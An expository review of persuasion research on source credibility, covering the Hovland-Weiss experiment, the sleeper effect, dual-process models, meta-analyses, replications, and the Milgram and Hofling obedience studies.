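# How Perceived Expertise Changes Belief: Source Credibility in Persuasion Research

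## How source credibility is tested, from the 1951 Yale experiment onward

Source credibility is how believable an audience finds the source of a message. Psychologists study it by attributing the same text to different sources and measuring how much people's opinions change with each one. Few people can check for themselves whether a drug is safe or a reactor will work, so they rely mostly on what others tell them. The experiments try to measure how much the source affects belief, apart from the reasons the source gives.

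In the early 1950s, Carl Hovland and his colleagues at Yale University distinguished two parts of credibility. Expertise is how capable the audience thinks the source is of knowing the truth about the topic, and trustworthiness is how honestly the audience expects the source to say what it believes. A source can rate high on one and low on the other. Readers may, for example, consider a tobacco company's chemist highly expert but hardly trustworthy. Because both are the audience's judgments, a convincing impostor counts as more expert than a real authority whom nobody recognises.

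### One message, two names

Outside the laboratory, experts tend to have better arguments than laypeople. If a physician persuades more people than a faith healer does, the reason may be the physician's name or the evidence presented. Researchers separate the two by putting a credible name on some copies of a message and a doubtful name on the others, then distributing the copies at random. Because everyone reads the same arguments, any difference in opinion between the groups, beyond what chance would produce, has to come from the name.

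Earlier studies had not clearly isolated the effect of a source's credibility. In the "prestige" studies of the 1930s and 1940s, people said whether they agreed with a statement that carried somebody's name, and they usually agreed more when the name had high prestige. But they could see the name as they answered, so they may have been responding to the person more than to the statement. In wartime research for the US Army, Hovland, Lumsdaine and Sheffield found that an orientation film changed opinions less among viewers who took it for propaganda. They could not tell from this whether suspicion had weakened the film's effect or whether suspicious people are harder to persuade in general.

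### The Yale experiment

In *The Influence of Source Credibility on Communication Effectiveness*, Hovland and Weiss (1951) chose which source's name each reader saw, and later asked for readers' opinions without mentioning any source.

The subjects were students in an advanced undergraduate history course at Yale. They first filled in what looked like a general opinion survey. It contained questions on four controversial topics, scattered among unrelated ones, and a long list of authors and publications to rate for trustworthiness. Five days later the senior experimenter came to the class as a guest lecturer and handed out booklets of four articles, one on each topic, each ending with the name of its author or periodical. The students then answered a second questionnaire about their opinions and about the facts in the articles. Four weeks later, without warning, they answered it again.

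Each topic had two sources, one intended to seem more trustworthy than the other. An article on whether anyone could yet build a practicable atomic submarine was attributed either to Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who had directed the wartime Los Alamos laboratory, or to *Pravda*, the newspaper of the Soviet Communist Party. The sources on selling antihistamines without a prescription were a medical journal and a mass-circulation picture magazine. Those on the steel shortage were the bulletin of a national planning board and an anti-labor newspaper columnist, and those on the future of movie theaters were *Fortune* magazine and a movie-gossip columnist. The students' ratings confirmed the intended differences. About 94% considered Oppenheimer trustworthy, compared with 1% for *Pravda*. The gap was smallest on steel, where 81% considered the bulletin trustworthy and 17% the columnist.

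Hovland and Weiss wrote two versions of every article, one on each side of the issue. Both versions used essentially the same facts, so that either a credible or a doubtful source could plausibly have written either one. Each booklet attributed two articles to credible sources and two to doubtful ones. Course attendance was optional, and only 61 of the 223 students who supplied some data were present on all three occasions. These 61 students read four articles each, so the main analysis used 244 readings, 122 for each kind of source.

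The experiment measured net change, the percentage of readings after which the student's opinion had moved toward the article's position minus the percentage after which it had moved away.

| Article | High credibility, just after reading | High credibility, change over next four weeks | Low credibility, just after reading | Low credibility, change over next four weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antihistamines | 22.6 | −6.5 | 13.3 | +6.7 |
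| Atomic submarines | 36.0 | −16.0 | 0.0 | +13.9 |
| Steel shortage | 22.9 | −11.4 | −3.8 | +15.4 |
| Movie theaters | 12.9 | −9.7 | 16.7 | −6.7 |
| All four | 23.0 | −10.7 | 6.6 | +7.4 |

Just after reading, the net change in opinion was 23.0% for articles attributed to credible sources and 6.6% for those attributed to doubtful ones, a gap that chance would produce less than once in a hundred times. Many readers changed their opinions when the text was attributed to Oppenheimer, but the same text attributed to *Pravda* produced no net change. For the movie article, the gossip columnist was slightly more persuasive than *Fortune*, though with about 30 readings on each side, that reversal may be due to chance.

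The students learned the facts about equally well from either kind of source. Out of four quiz questions per article, they averaged 3.36 correct under the credible names and 3.26 under the doubtful ones. Four weeks later, the averages were 2.58 and 2.67. So readers had taken in the content of articles whose authors they distrusted, but had not accepted it. Hovland and Weiss paraphrased this reaction as "I know what he is saying, but I don't believe it."

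The author's name also affected how fair and well supported students found identical articles. Among students who already agreed with an article, 78.3% thought the author had presented the facts fairly when the name was credible and 60.5% when it was not. Among those who disagreed or had no opinion, the figures were 57.9% and 51.9%. Asked whether the facts justified the conclusion, 71.7% of students who already agreed said yes under a credible name, compared with 36.7% of those who disagreed or had no opinion under a doubtful one. Readers who say they rejected an article because it was one-sided may therefore have been influenced partly by the author's name.

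Four weeks later, the credible sources had lost their advantage. Agreement with them had fallen from 23.0% to 12.3%, while agreement with the doubtful sources had risen from 6.6% to 14.0%.

Hovland and Weiss's design can't show how much of the 16.4-point gap was due to expertise, because the sources differed in both expertise and trustworthiness, and students rated only trustworthiness. Oppenheimer knew more about reactors than the editors of *Pravda*, but American students in 1951 also had good reason to think *Pravda* would lie to them. The gossip columnist was perhaps the closest of the sources to being merely uninformed, and hers was the article on which the credible name gave no advantage.

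The experiment also had no neutral source, so a difference between two sources may mean that the credible one increased persuasion or that the less credible one reduced it. Hovland and Weiss favoured the second explanation but said that future research would have to settle the question. Some later evidence supports them. In *The Sleeper Effect in Persuasion*, Kumkale and Albarracín (2004) combined experiments of this type and found that messages from credible sources were no more persuasive than messages with no source information. They presume that readers consider an unnamed source credible until something suggests otherwise.

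The sample was also small. The 23.0% is a net 28 readings out of 122, and the 6.6% is a net 8. The later rise for the doubtful sources amounts to 9 more readings.

### How large the effect is

Most later researchers report an effect size instead of a percentage of people who moved. The usual one, written *d* (or *g*, a close relative), is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individuals spread around their group's average:

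*d* = (average of group A − average of group B) / standard deviation

If readers of the credible version average 9 on a 15-point agreement scale, readers of the other version average 7.5, and the standard deviation is 3, the effect size *d* is 0.5. The average reader in the first group agrees more strongly than about 69% of readers in the second. Under the statistician Jacob Cohen's convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

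Some researchers report the share of variance explained, meaning how much of the variation in readers' opinions is associated with the name they saw. For two groups of equal size, the share is *d*² / (*d*² + 4), so a medium effect explains about 6%. The share is small because readers' opinions differ for many reasons besides the name.

*Source Effects in Communication and Persuasion Research* (Wilson and Sherrell, 1993) is a meta-analysis, a study that averages results over many experiments. Changing the source explained 9% of the variance on average (a *d* of about 0.63). The contrast between expert and inexpert sources had the largest effect, explaining 16% (a *d* of about 0.87).

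These figures are almost certainly too high, because the 9% is an average over studies that reported significant findings. A finding is significant when chance alone would seldom produce one so large, and in a small study only a large difference qualifies. An experiment with 30 readers per group needs a *d* of roughly 0.52, which is over 6% of the variance, so no such study with a smaller result could enter the average. Suppose the true effect is 0.3, or about 2% of the variance. Around one experiment in five would, by chance, overestimate it by enough to reach significance, and the results of those experiments would average about 0.66, or close to 10%. The true figure may not be 2%, but a true figure of 2% could produce an average like Wilson and Sherrell's, so their 9% is best read as an upper limit. A single average also hides how much the effect varies with the audience. Kumkale, Albarracín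 and Seignourel later examined that variation in *The Effects of Source Credibility in the Presence or Absence of Prior Attitudes* (2010).

### The sleeper effect

The four-week result attracted more attention than the immediate one. Hovland, Lumsdaine and Sheffield had seen a similar pattern with Army films, whose viewers differed more from non-viewers after nine weeks than after five days. They named this delayed gain the sleeper effect and suggested that people forget the source of a message sooner than its content.

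Hovland and Weiss doubted that people had to forget a source for its influence to fade. Of the students who had disagreed with an untrustworthy source, 55% could still name it after four weeks. Hovland and Weiss proposed that people gradually stop associating the content with its source, so that a person thinking about submarines no longer thinks of *Pravda* unless asked. In 1953 Herbert Kelman and Hovland tested the idea by reminding some participants of the source just before the delayed opinion measure. The reminder restored the difference in influence between credible and non-credible sources.

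Kelman and Hovland's experiment is good evidence that source and content separate in memory, but much weaker evidence that a distrusted message becomes more persuasive over time. Kumkale and Albarracín calculated that agreement with the non-credible source fell by 0.21 standard deviations among people who were reminded of the source and rose by 0.11 among people who were not. Both figures are compatible with no change.

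Suppose a trusted source moves opinion by 20 points and a distrusted one by 8, and a month later the figures are 10 and 8. The gap has shrunk from 12 points to 2, although the distrusted source has no more influence than before. Researchers call this a relative sleeper effect, and Hovland and Weiss tested only for this kind. An absolute sleeper effect requires agreement with the distrusted message to rise, and to rise more than it does among people who never saw the message, since opinions can drift by themselves.

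Gillig and Greenwald (1974), in *Is It Time to Lay the Sleeper Effect to Rest?*, tested for the absolute sleeper effect, in which agreement with a message from a low-credibility source rises over time. They ran seven replications at Ohio State University with 656 participants, using videotaped messages against penicillin, against annual medical checkups, and in favour of massive doses of vitamin C. In the first two replications, the source was either a "leading medical researcher" or a "nature therapist" hostile to modern medicine. In later ones, participants in the low-credibility groups heard only that the content was not necessarily factual. When participants had no counterarguments ready, opinions collected 10 to 14 days later showed the familiar closing gap between the high- and low-credibility groups, because the credible source lost influence while agreement with the low-credibility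 messages stayed flat. Only about 270 of the 656 participants bear on the low-credibility result, but they were enough to detect a rise of half a point on the 15-point scale with 95% probability.

Gillig and Greenwald then reread the earlier laboratory studies of the sleeper effect and found that none had reported a statistically reliable rise in agreement with the low-credibility source over time. Researchers had, with little comment, begun to accept a narrowing gap between the high- and low-credibility groups as evidence instead. About three-quarters of the recent textbooks on Gillig and Greenwald's shelves presented the effect as established.

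The sleeper effect, in which a message becomes more persuasive over time, does occur, but under rather special conditions. In 1978 Charles Gruder and colleagues set out what a fair test would need: a message that persuades by itself, a discounting cue (information that makes people distrust the message) strong enough to cancel its effect, and enough time for people to stop connecting the two, but not so much that the message loses all its force. They found the effect with an article against the four-day work week. Pratkanis, Leippe and colleagues (1988), in *In Search of Reliable Persuasion Effects*, ran 17 experiments to find out which parts of that procedure mattered. Sixteen used short messages on a computer screen and yielded 26 tests of the effect. Five of those tests were significant, four of them in conditions where the cue followed the message.

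The seventeenth experiment repeated Gruder's procedure. Students read the 1,000-word article and underlined its main points. An editor's note, which some students read before the article and others after it, said that new research had shown the conclusion to be false. The students then rated the communicator and gave their opinions. Six weeks later an interviewer telephoned them, ostensibly for a different survey. Opposition to the four-day week had risen among students who read the note last but not among those who read it first. Only 8.4% of those who had read the article could recall what the note said.

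Pratkanis and colleagues concluded that the sleeper effect appears reliably when people pick out a message's important arguments, then see a discounting cue, such as a note that the source is unreliable, and immediately rate the source's trustworthiness. They explain the effect by treating the message and the cue as opposing influences that fade at different speeds. In a hypothetical case, an article raises agreement by 10 points and the note lowers it by 9, for a net gain of 1. Six weeks later, the article's influence has fallen to 7 and the note's to 2, so the net gain has grown to 5 even though both influences have weakened. When the warning comes first, readers argue against the message as they read, so the message never gains an influence that could outlast the warning.

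Kumkale and Albarracín pooled 72 data sets. After a discounting cue, agreement rose over time by an average of 0.08 standard deviations, the same as in control groups that had read no message. Overall, they found a relative sleeper effect but not an absolute one. When the cue came after the message and readers had the ability and motivation to think about the message, agreement rose by about 0.25 standard deviations, more than in the control groups.

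Much of this evidence concerns disclaimers rather than sources. In the 15 data sets where the cue was a disclaimer like Gruder's editor's note, persuasion rose by 0.22 over time. In the 45 where it was a non-credible source, the rise was 0.02. Timing explains part of the difference, since the disclaimers always followed the message and the sources mostly preceded it. But even when a non-credible source came last, the rise was only 0.09, with a margin of error that includes zero. Persuasion fell by 0.21 for messages with a credible source or some other reason for acceptance. When readers know from the start that they distrust the author, the article tends to stay about as persuasive as it was on the first day, while the same article from a trusted author becomes less persuasive and the gap between them narrows.

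## When people rely on the source and when on the arguments

In two experiments from around 1970, a credible source changed people's opinions on topics that mattered little to them but had no reliable effect on topics that mattered a lot. Around 1980, psychologists developed two theories that could explain such findings, Shelly Chaiken's heuristic-systematic model and Richard Petty and John Cacioppo's elaboration likelihood model. Both start from the premise that thinking takes effort. For example, it takes time and knowledge to judge whether an argument about reactor safety is sound, but hardly any of either to notice that its author is a nuclear engineer.

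### The heuristic-systematic model

Chaiken distinguishes two ways of judging a message. In systematic processing, people examine the arguments and whatever else they know that bears on the conclusion. In heuristic processing, they apply a simple rule, such as "experts know best" or "the majority is probably right," to something they can notice at a glance. Chaiken and Ledgerwood write in *A Theory of Heuristic and Systematic Information Processing* that people learn these rules from experience. Because experts have usually been right, people expect the next expert to be right too, and they may apply the rule without being aware of it.

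In the model, people also prefer to make as little effort as possible, but they want to reach a certain level of confidence, which Chaiken calls the sufficiency threshold. Suppose a shopper would be content to be 70% sure that a new sweetener is safe, and a toxicologist's endorsement makes her 75% sure. She stops there. If she is pregnant and wants to be 95% sure, the endorsement leaves her 20 points short, so she reads the evidence. A reason to doubt the toxicologist would also lead her to read the evidence, because it would lower her confidence. But if she cannot follow the toxicology, she has to rely on the endorsement, however much the question matters to her. Researchers later tested this prediction on mock jurors who heard complex testimony.

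This assumes she wants to be right. In later versions of the model, people may also want to defend a belief they cherish or get along with others. A person defending a belief may apply "experts know best" when the expert agrees with her and switch to "outsiders can't be trusted" when the expert disagrees.

In *Heuristic Versus Systematic Information Processing*, Chaiken (1980) tested the original theory on 207 students at the University of Massachusetts. They read an interview in which a university administrator either praised or insulted undergraduates, then gave two or six arguments for a proposal such as a switch to trimesters. Students who expected to discuss the same proposal at a later session changed their opinions more after six arguments than after two, regardless of the administrator's manner. Students who expected to discuss something else were influenced by his manner but not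 by the number of arguments. Chaiken varied the administrator's likability, not his expertise, so her experiment supports the general theory but does not show that people use expertise in the same way.

### The elaboration likelihood model

Elaboration is how much thought a person gives to the arguments in a message. Petty and Cacioppo treat it as a continuum. Toward the high end, people form opinions by evaluating the arguments, which is called the central route. They take the peripheral route toward the low end, relying on cues such as the source's credentials or good looks. Like Chaiken, Petty and Cacioppo hold that people think hard only when they are both motivated and able to.

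In this model, expertise can influence belief in three ways, depending on how much thought people are giving the message:

- People who are thinking very little may use expertise as a shortcut and accept the conclusion because an expert holds it.
- People who are thinking hard may interpret the arguments more favourably. A vague statistic can look sounder when an epidemiologist cites it.
- People who have not decided whether a message deserves their attention may read it more closely because an expert wrote it.

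Reading closely makes people more persuaded by strong arguments and less persuaded by weak ones. If people read an expert more closely, an expert with weak arguments could persuade fewer of them than an unknown author with the same arguments. Puckett and colleagues found this pattern in 1983 with socially attractive sources, whose attractiveness raised agreement when the arguments were strong and lowered it when they were weak. Kruglanski and Thompson (1999) describe the experiment in *Persuasion by a Single Route*.

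Because the model gives expertise three possible roles, researchers can fit it to almost any result after the fact. They can use it to make a definite prediction only if they know beforehand how much thought participants will give the message.

The two theories differ mainly over how the source's influence changes when people think harder. Petty and Cacioppo expect the source to lose influence as the arguments gain it. Chaiken treats the two ways of thinking as independent, so their effects can add up, cancel out or shape each other. Kruglanski and Thompson report that Petty and Cacioppo's model allows some overlap between its routes at most points on the continuum, so Chaiken and Ledgerwood overstate the contrast when they describe those routes as mutually exclusive. A sharper difference is that in Chaiken's model, a personally important topic can make people rely more on expertise, because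 they search harder for any rule that might help. In 1988, Sorrentino and colleagues found this effect among participants with a strong preference for certainty, who were influenced more by the source's expertise when the topic was personally relevant.

### The exam experiment

Petty, Cacioppo and Goldman (1981) ran the best-known test of how personal relevance changes the effect of expertise, reported in *Personal Involvement as a Determinant of Argument-Based Persuasion*. They told 145 undergraduates at the University of Missouri that the chancellor was collecting recommendations for new policies, and that the psychology department was rating recordings of these recommendations for broadcast quality. Each student heard one recording over headphones. In every recording, the same man argued that seniors should have to pass a comprehensive exam in their major before graduating.

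Petty and colleagues varied when the changes would take effect, who had written the report behind the recording, and how strong the arguments were. They told half the students that the changes would take effect the following year, when the exam could affect them, and the rest that they would take effect in ten years. Half were told that the report came from the Carnegie Commission on Higher Education, chaired by a Princeton professor, and the rest that it came from a class at a local high school. Half heard strong arguments, such as data showing that exams had reversed a decline in test scores at other universities. The others heard weak ones, for example that a friend of the author had taken such an exam and now had a prestigious academic job.

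Both versions contained eight arguments and were the same length. This removed a weakness Petty and colleagues had identified in Chaiken's design, where readers could see that six arguments were more than two without thinking about any of them. The sources were also a better test of expertise than Oppenheimer and *Pravda*, because students had little reason to suspect a high-school class of lying.

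The table shows each group's average opinion of the exam, in standardised units close to standard deviations. Another 18 students, who heard no recording, averaged −0.18.

| Source | Next year, strong arguments | Next year, weak arguments | In ten years, strong arguments | In ten years, weak arguments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carnegie Commission | 0.64 | −0.38 | 0.40 | 0.25 |
| High-school class | 0.61 | −0.58 | −0.12 | −0.64 |

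For next year's exam, which could affect the students, the two Carnegie figures average 0.13 and the two high-school figures average 0.015, so the effect of expertise was about 0.12. For the exam ten years away, it was 0.71. Argument quality shows the opposite pattern. Strong arguments beat weak ones by about 1.11 when the exam was close and by 0.34 when it was distant. With the exam ten years away, a weak case from the Carnegie Commission did somewhat better than a strong case from the high-school class, although a gap of that size could be due to chance.

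These numbers fit the theory very well, but they are imprecise. The experiment split 145 students into eight groups of about 18. The claim that expertise mattered more for the distant exam rests on a test statistic of *F* = 3.92, barely above the conventional threshold of 3.91 for an experiment of this size. The difference between 0.71 and 0.12 is about 0.59, and the *F* value implies a margin of error of about the same size, so the true difference could be close to zero or as large as 1.2. The 0.12 itself has a margin of roughly 0.4, so the experiment can't rule out that expertise had a medium-sized effect even on the students with most at stake. The evidence that argument quality mattered more for the close exam is firmer (*F* = 6.05).

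Petty and colleagues also asked students to rate how qualified the speaker was, on a scale from 1 to 11. The expert label raised the average rating from 5.7 to 6.8, while strong arguments raised it from 4.9 to 7.6. Students apparently inferred expertise more from the quality of the arguments than from the label. The effects of source and arguments are therefore harder to separate than they appear from the study's design, because a good argument is also a sign of a competent speaker.

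The students with the most at stake seem to have evaluated the arguments more critically than the others did, though they did not remember more of them. Readers at Yale had similarly learned the facts in *Pravda*'s articles without accepting them.

### Ambiguous arguments

The exam arguments were clearly good or clearly bad, but real arguments are often mixed. In *Heuristic processing can bias systematic processing* (1994), Chaiken and Maheswaran studied how readers respond to mixed arguments. Participants read a favourable description of a new answering machine, the XT-100, supposedly from either *Consumer Reports*, a product-testing magazine, or a promotional pamphlet by the discount chain Kmart. The description contained strong arguments, weak arguments or a mixture. Some participants believed that they were among a few people whose views would count heavily and that the machine would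 be sold in their area. Others believed that they were among many people whose individual opinions hardly mattered and that it would be sold elsewhere. Afterwards, all participants gave their opinion of the machine and listed the thoughts they'd had while reading.

People who thought their opinion unimportant followed the source and ignored the arguments. Among those who thought it important, the result depended on the arguments. When clear arguments contradicted the source, as when *Consumer Reports* made a weak case, only the arguments affected opinions. When the arguments and the source agreed, each had its own effect. When the arguments were mixed, the source influenced what careful readers thought of them. Chaiken and Ledgerwood report that the thoughts these readers listed were more favourable under the magazine's name than under Kmart's, and that these thoughts affected opinions of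 the machine.

Careful reading therefore protects people from a misleading name mainly when the arguments are clear enough to contradict it. The source's name may also have influenced how students at Yale read identical articles, which they judged to be fairer when they were attributed to a credible source. Letting the source affect how people interpret evidence may be reasonable, since an ambiguous test result probably does mean more when a competent laboratory reports it, and Bayesian models of sources allow for this.

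The experiment is weaker evidence about expertise in particular. Kmart, unlike *Consumer Reports*, sells answering machines, so participants had as much reason to doubt Kmart's honesty as its expertise.

### What the pooled experiments show

Both theories imply that source credibility matters most to people who know or care little about a topic. In 2010 Kumkale and colleagues tested this in 53 data sets with 4,502 participants, all from studies that had measured opinions at least twice. Credible sources were more persuasive than non-credible ones by an average of *d* = 0.42 just after the message and 0.23 about two weeks later. The 0.42 is well below the 0.63 implied by Wilson and Sherrell's average of significant results.

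Kumkale and colleagues then separated studies of topics people probably already had attitudes about, such as gun control, from studies of topics they could not have had attitudes about, such as a fictitious product. The table shows the immediate effects.

| Audience or topic | No prior attitude | Prior attitude |
|---|---|---|
| Low or moderate knowledge | 0.75 | 0.33 |
| High knowledge | 0.46 | 0.24 |
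| Low personal relevance | 0.62 | 0.31 |
| High personal relevance | 0.73 | 0.33 |

Credibility had its largest effect, 0.75, on people who had neither a prior attitude nor much knowledge. The effect was smaller, 0.46, for people who had no prior attitude but knew more, as both theories predict. Among people who already had an attitude, knowledge made no reliable difference. Kumkale and colleagues suggest that these people can answer from their existing attitude, so they need the source less, whether or not they can think the message through.

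The figures for personal relevance are harder to reconcile with the theories. Among people with prior attitudes, credibility mattered about as much on relevant topics (0.33, from ten data sets) as on irrelevant ones (0.31, from 18). The 0.73 for people without prior attitudes is weak evidence because it comes from only two data sets. The Missouri students heard a case for something they were inclined to oppose, so their experiment belongs with the prior-attitude studies, where the pooled data do not show the pattern that Petty and colleagues reported. However, Petty and colleagues assigned relevance at random and kept everything else the same, whereas Kumkale and colleagues had to compare separate studies that also differed in topic, audience and source. Those differences could have hidden a real effect of relevance.

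The results over time support the theories better. Petty, Cacioppo and Chaiken all expect opinions based on shortcuts to fade sooner than opinions based on arguments. When people had no prior attitude and limited knowledge, the advantage of credible sources fell from 0.75 to 0.35. In groups that read a message with no source, persuasion fell by only 0.07.

### Attempts to replicate the role of thinking

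Large replications have tested a related prediction of the elaboration likelihood model, that people who enjoy effortful thinking should respond more to the difference between strong and weak arguments. Researchers measure this enjoyment with a personality scale called need for cognition. Cacioppo, Petty and Morris reported the predicted effect in 1983, again with arguments for comprehensive exams. The combination of need for cognition and argument quality explained 17% of the variance in their data.

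Ebersole, Atherton and colleagues (2016), in *Many Labs 3*, repeated the test with 2,365 students at 20 North American sites and found no such pattern (*F* = 0.13). Students rated strong arguments above weak ones, but argument quality explained only about 3% of the variance, compared with 59% in 1983. The shorter questionnaire for need for cognition was less reliable than the original (coefficients of 0.67 and 0.87), but Ebersole and colleagues doubted that this fully explained the failure in so large a sample. The sites where argument quality had the most effect did not tend to show the expected pattern either.

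Luttrell, Petty and Xu (2017) responded with an experiment comparing a revised procedure with the Many Labs one. The predicted pattern appeared only under the revised procedure. *Observe, Hypothesize, Test, Repeat* (Ebersole, Alaei and colleagues, 2017) then repeated the comparison at nine sites with 1,219 participants. The revised procedure again produced the pattern, but the effect was much smaller, equivalent to about 2.4% of the variance. The study could not confirm that the revised procedure worked better than the Many Labs one (*p* = 0.135). Part of the drop from 17% is to be expected, because the 1983 experiment compared only people from the top and bottom thirds of the scale, which makes a difference look larger than it is across the whole population.

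None of these projects varied the source, so they neither confirm nor refute the exam experiment's finding about expertise. They do give reason to be cautious about its size. If enjoyment of thinking explains only a few percent of the variance in how people respond to arguments, an experiment with 18 people per group is unlikely to have measured an effect of similar size accurately.

### One process or two

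Kruglanski and Thompson accept that motivation and ability matter but reject the division into two routes. In their view, facts about the source and arguments about the issue are both evidence, and people draw conclusions from both in the same way, by combining a general belief with a particular fact. Their example is Dr. Smith, an environmental specialist who wants to prohibit freon in household appliances because it destroys the ozone layer. One listener believes in banning anything that thins the ozone layer, learns from Smith that freon does so, and concludes that the ban is right. Another has no view about ozone but believes that experts' opinions are valid, learns that Smith is an expert, and reaches the same conclusion.

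On this account, evidence takes more effort to use when it is long, complex or unclear, whether it concerns the author or the issue. Most experiments don't separate the difficulty of the evidence from its subject. In the exam experiment, students got a brief description of the source but eight developed arguments. Uninterested students may have relied on the Carnegie name because it was easier to use. If so, a ten-page record of a forecaster's past successes and failures should influence mainly readers who care about the topic, and a one-line argument could sway readers who don't. Kruglanski and Thompson report new data that fit their account.

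An experiment that Chaiken and Ledgerwood describe also suggests that careful people treat such cues as evidence. In 1998 Darke and colleagues told students that 80% of their fellow students supported, or opposed, comprehensive exams, according to a poll of either ten students or 1,000. Students whom the policy would affect gave more weight to the larger poll, while the others gave both polls the same weight. With no arguments to read, the affected students had considered how good the poll was as evidence.

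Fifteen sets of commentators, including groups led by Petty and by Chaiken, responded to the single-route proposal, and Kruglanski and Thompson answered them in *The illusory second mode, or the cue is the message* (1999). Defenders of two routes can reply that the routes are ways of thinking, not categories of information, so the objection misreads the distinction. In the elaboration likelihood model, a spokesperson's good looks can be a shortcut for someone who is barely paying attention, and relevant evidence for someone thinking hard about whether a beauty product works. Defenders also point out that opinions people form by thinking about arguments last longer, predict behaviour better and stand up better to counterarguments.

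Credibility effects faded quickly in Kumkale and colleagues' data, which fits the two-route view. It would also fit a single process in which people forget a one-line credential sooner than a page of arguments. An experiment could distinguish these explanations by making the information about the source as long and difficult as the information about the issue, then measuring opinions again some weeks later.

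## Titles, uniforms and credentials as signals of expertise

In most of these experiments, the researcher told participants who the source was. Outside experiments, people usually have to infer expertise from cues such as a title, a degree, an employer's name or a white coat. These cues are often informative, because few people without medical training work as doctors. But anyone can buy a white coat or claim a title over the telephone, and listeners seldom check.

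### The authority principle

In *Influence*, a popular book on why people agree to requests, the social psychologist Robert Cialdini calls the tendency to defer to authorities the authority principle. He considers deference sensible most of the time, because physicians, judges and executives have typically gained their positions through superior knowledge and judgment. But because deferring usually serves them well, people come to do it without thinking, and then they respond to symbols of authority as readily as to actual authority. Cialdini sorts these symbols into titles, clothes and trappings such as expensive cars. One of his examples is a long-running television commercial in which Robert Young, an actor famous for playing a doctor, recommended decaffeinated coffee for health reasons. The coffee sold well even though viewers knew Young was an actor.

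As a defence, Cialdini suggests asking whether the authority is truly an expert and how truthful the expert is likely to be in the situation. These questions concern expertise and trustworthiness. Cialdini's *Influence, New and Expanded* uses the term "credible authority" for a person who has both.

The word "authority" also covers people who are in charge, such as a police officer, who can give orders even if she knows little about the matter. According to Margin Notes' *Authority*, a summary of the newer edition, Cialdini now distinguishes being "in authority", or having the power to give orders, from being "an authority", or having expertise. He holds that commands from a boss tend to provoke resistance while expertise wins willing cooperation. The same person often has both kinds of authority. In one experiment in the summary, 5% of investment bankers donated a day's salary to charity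 after a standard letter and 12% after a personal letter from their chief executive. The chief executive knew about the charities but could also affect the bankers' careers, so either expertise or power could explain the difference.

Much of Cialdini's evidence shows what people did when asked by someone who was in charge or appeared to be. Such obedience does not require belief. *Conflict experience and resolution underlying obedience to authority* (2023) defines obedience as complying with a legitimate authority even when the demand conflicts with one's own values. A soldier, for example, may carry out an order he thinks is foolish. People can also believe an expert without complying, as when a smoker believes her doctor's warnings but keeps smoking.

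### Milgram's ordinary man

In 1961 and 1962, the psychologist Stanley Milgram ran experiments in which a researcher told participants to give another man increasingly strong electric shocks, up to 450 volts, for wrong answers. The shocks were fake and the man was an accomplice. Cialdini describes participants who trembled, bit their lips and begged the researcher to let them stop, yet carried on. Their distress suggests that they were obeying orders they disagreed with.

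To show that the researcher's authority was responsible, Cialdini cites a version of Milgram's experiment in which the researcher sat in the victim's chair and a fellow participant ordered the shocks to continue. Everyone stopped, but the researcher was asking them to, so those who refused the fellow participant were also obeying the researcher. Haslam, Loughnan and Perry (2014), in *Meta-Milgram*, similarly left this version out of their main analysis because going to 450 volts meant disobeying the researcher.

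Haslam and colleagues collected results from other versions of Milgram's experiment that better separate position from expertise. In two of them, the researcher left the room and an accomplice posing as another participant proposed the shock levels.

| Who directed the shocks | Participants who went to 450 volts |
|---|---|
| Researcher, in the room | 25 of 40 (62.5%) |
| Researcher, who gave instructions and then left | 9 of 40 (22.5%) |
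| Ordinary man whom the researcher had put in charge | 11 of 20 (55%) |
| Ordinary man whom nobody had put in charge | 4 of 20 (20%) |
| Nobody, because participants chose the level themselves | 1 of 40 (2.5%) |

The ordinary man lacked scientific standing in both versions. When the researcher had put him in charge, 11 of 20 participants went to the maximum, close to the rate for the researcher himself, compared with 4 of 20 when he only made suggestions. With groups this small, a gap of this size would occur by chance slightly less than one time in twenty, so the evidence is modest, but it suggests that position mattered more than expertise. The rate was also about as low for a researcher who had left the room, so the man's lack of scientific standing may not explain the low rate when he made suggestions.

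Yale's name had less effect on obedience than people often suppose. Milgram repeated one version in a shabby office in Bridgeport, Connecticut, where 19 of 40 participants went to 450 volts. At Yale, 26 of 40 had done so with the same script, but 20 of 40 did in a second run there with different actors. Haslam and colleagues analysed 21 versions together and found eight factors that reliably affected obedience, which included the legitimacy of the person giving the orders but not the setting.

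Recent studies have also found high obedience. In Grzyb and Dolinski's *Becoming a teacher can reduce obedience compared to being solely an examiner* (2025), 36 of 40 participants in the standard role pressed all ten switches, up to 150 volts. In another shock experiment, *A novel experimental approach to study disobedience to authority* (2021), 31 of 70 participants who had not disobeyed said they did so partly to help the science, for example by not biasing the data. Others thought it normal to follow an order or considered the shocks tolerable. Participants could have all of these reasons without having learned anything from an expert.

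### The nurses

In 1966, Charles Hofling and colleagues tested whether hospital nurses would follow an improper order from a doctor they didn't know. Simply Psychology's *Hofling Hospital Experiment (1966)* describes how a man calling himself Dr Smith telephoned 22 nurses and asked each to give a patient 20 milligrams of a drug. The drug was actually a harmless placebo, but its label gave 10 milligrams as the maximum daily dose. It was not on the ward's approved list, and hospital rules forbade giving medicine on a telephone order. Dr Smith said that he was in a hurry and would sign the form when he arrived. Twenty-one nurses began to comply before an observer stopped them.

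In *Influence*, Cialdini treats the nurses' compliance as automatic obedience to a bare title, in which they did not use their training. The nurses' own explanations were more varied. About half of those who complied had not noticed the overdose, and the rest assumed that a dose ordered by a doctor must be safe. The nurses also said that doctors often gave orders by telephone and became annoyed when anyone refused, so some may have complied to avoid trouble with a superior. Of these reasons, only trust in the doctor's knowledge is belief based on expertise. The nurses gave their explanations after learning that they had nearly given an overdose, which may have affected what they said.

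Hofling's experiment also had no comparison group of nurses who received the same order from someone without a title. Although 21 of 22 nurses complied, the experiment does not show how much of their compliance was due to the word "doctor".

Rank and Jacobson tried to replicate the result in 1977. They telephoned 18 nurses and ordered an overdose, and only 2 prepared to give it. The samples are small, but chance cannot plausibly account for the difference between 21 of 22 and 2 of 18. Simply Psychology lists three changes in the procedure:

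- The caller used the name of a real physician whom the nurses knew, not a stranger's.
- The drug was Valium, which nurses were familiar with, not an invented one.
- The nurses could consult their colleagues.

Because all three changed together, nobody can tell which one mattered. A known physician's name seems more likely to increase obedience than reduce it, so the other two are better candidates, although nurses may also find it easier to question a doctor they know. Familiarity with the drug could matter because a nurse who knows what too much Valium does can judge the order for herself. That would fit opinion research by Kumkale and colleagues, who found that credibility had less effect on people who knew more about a new topic.

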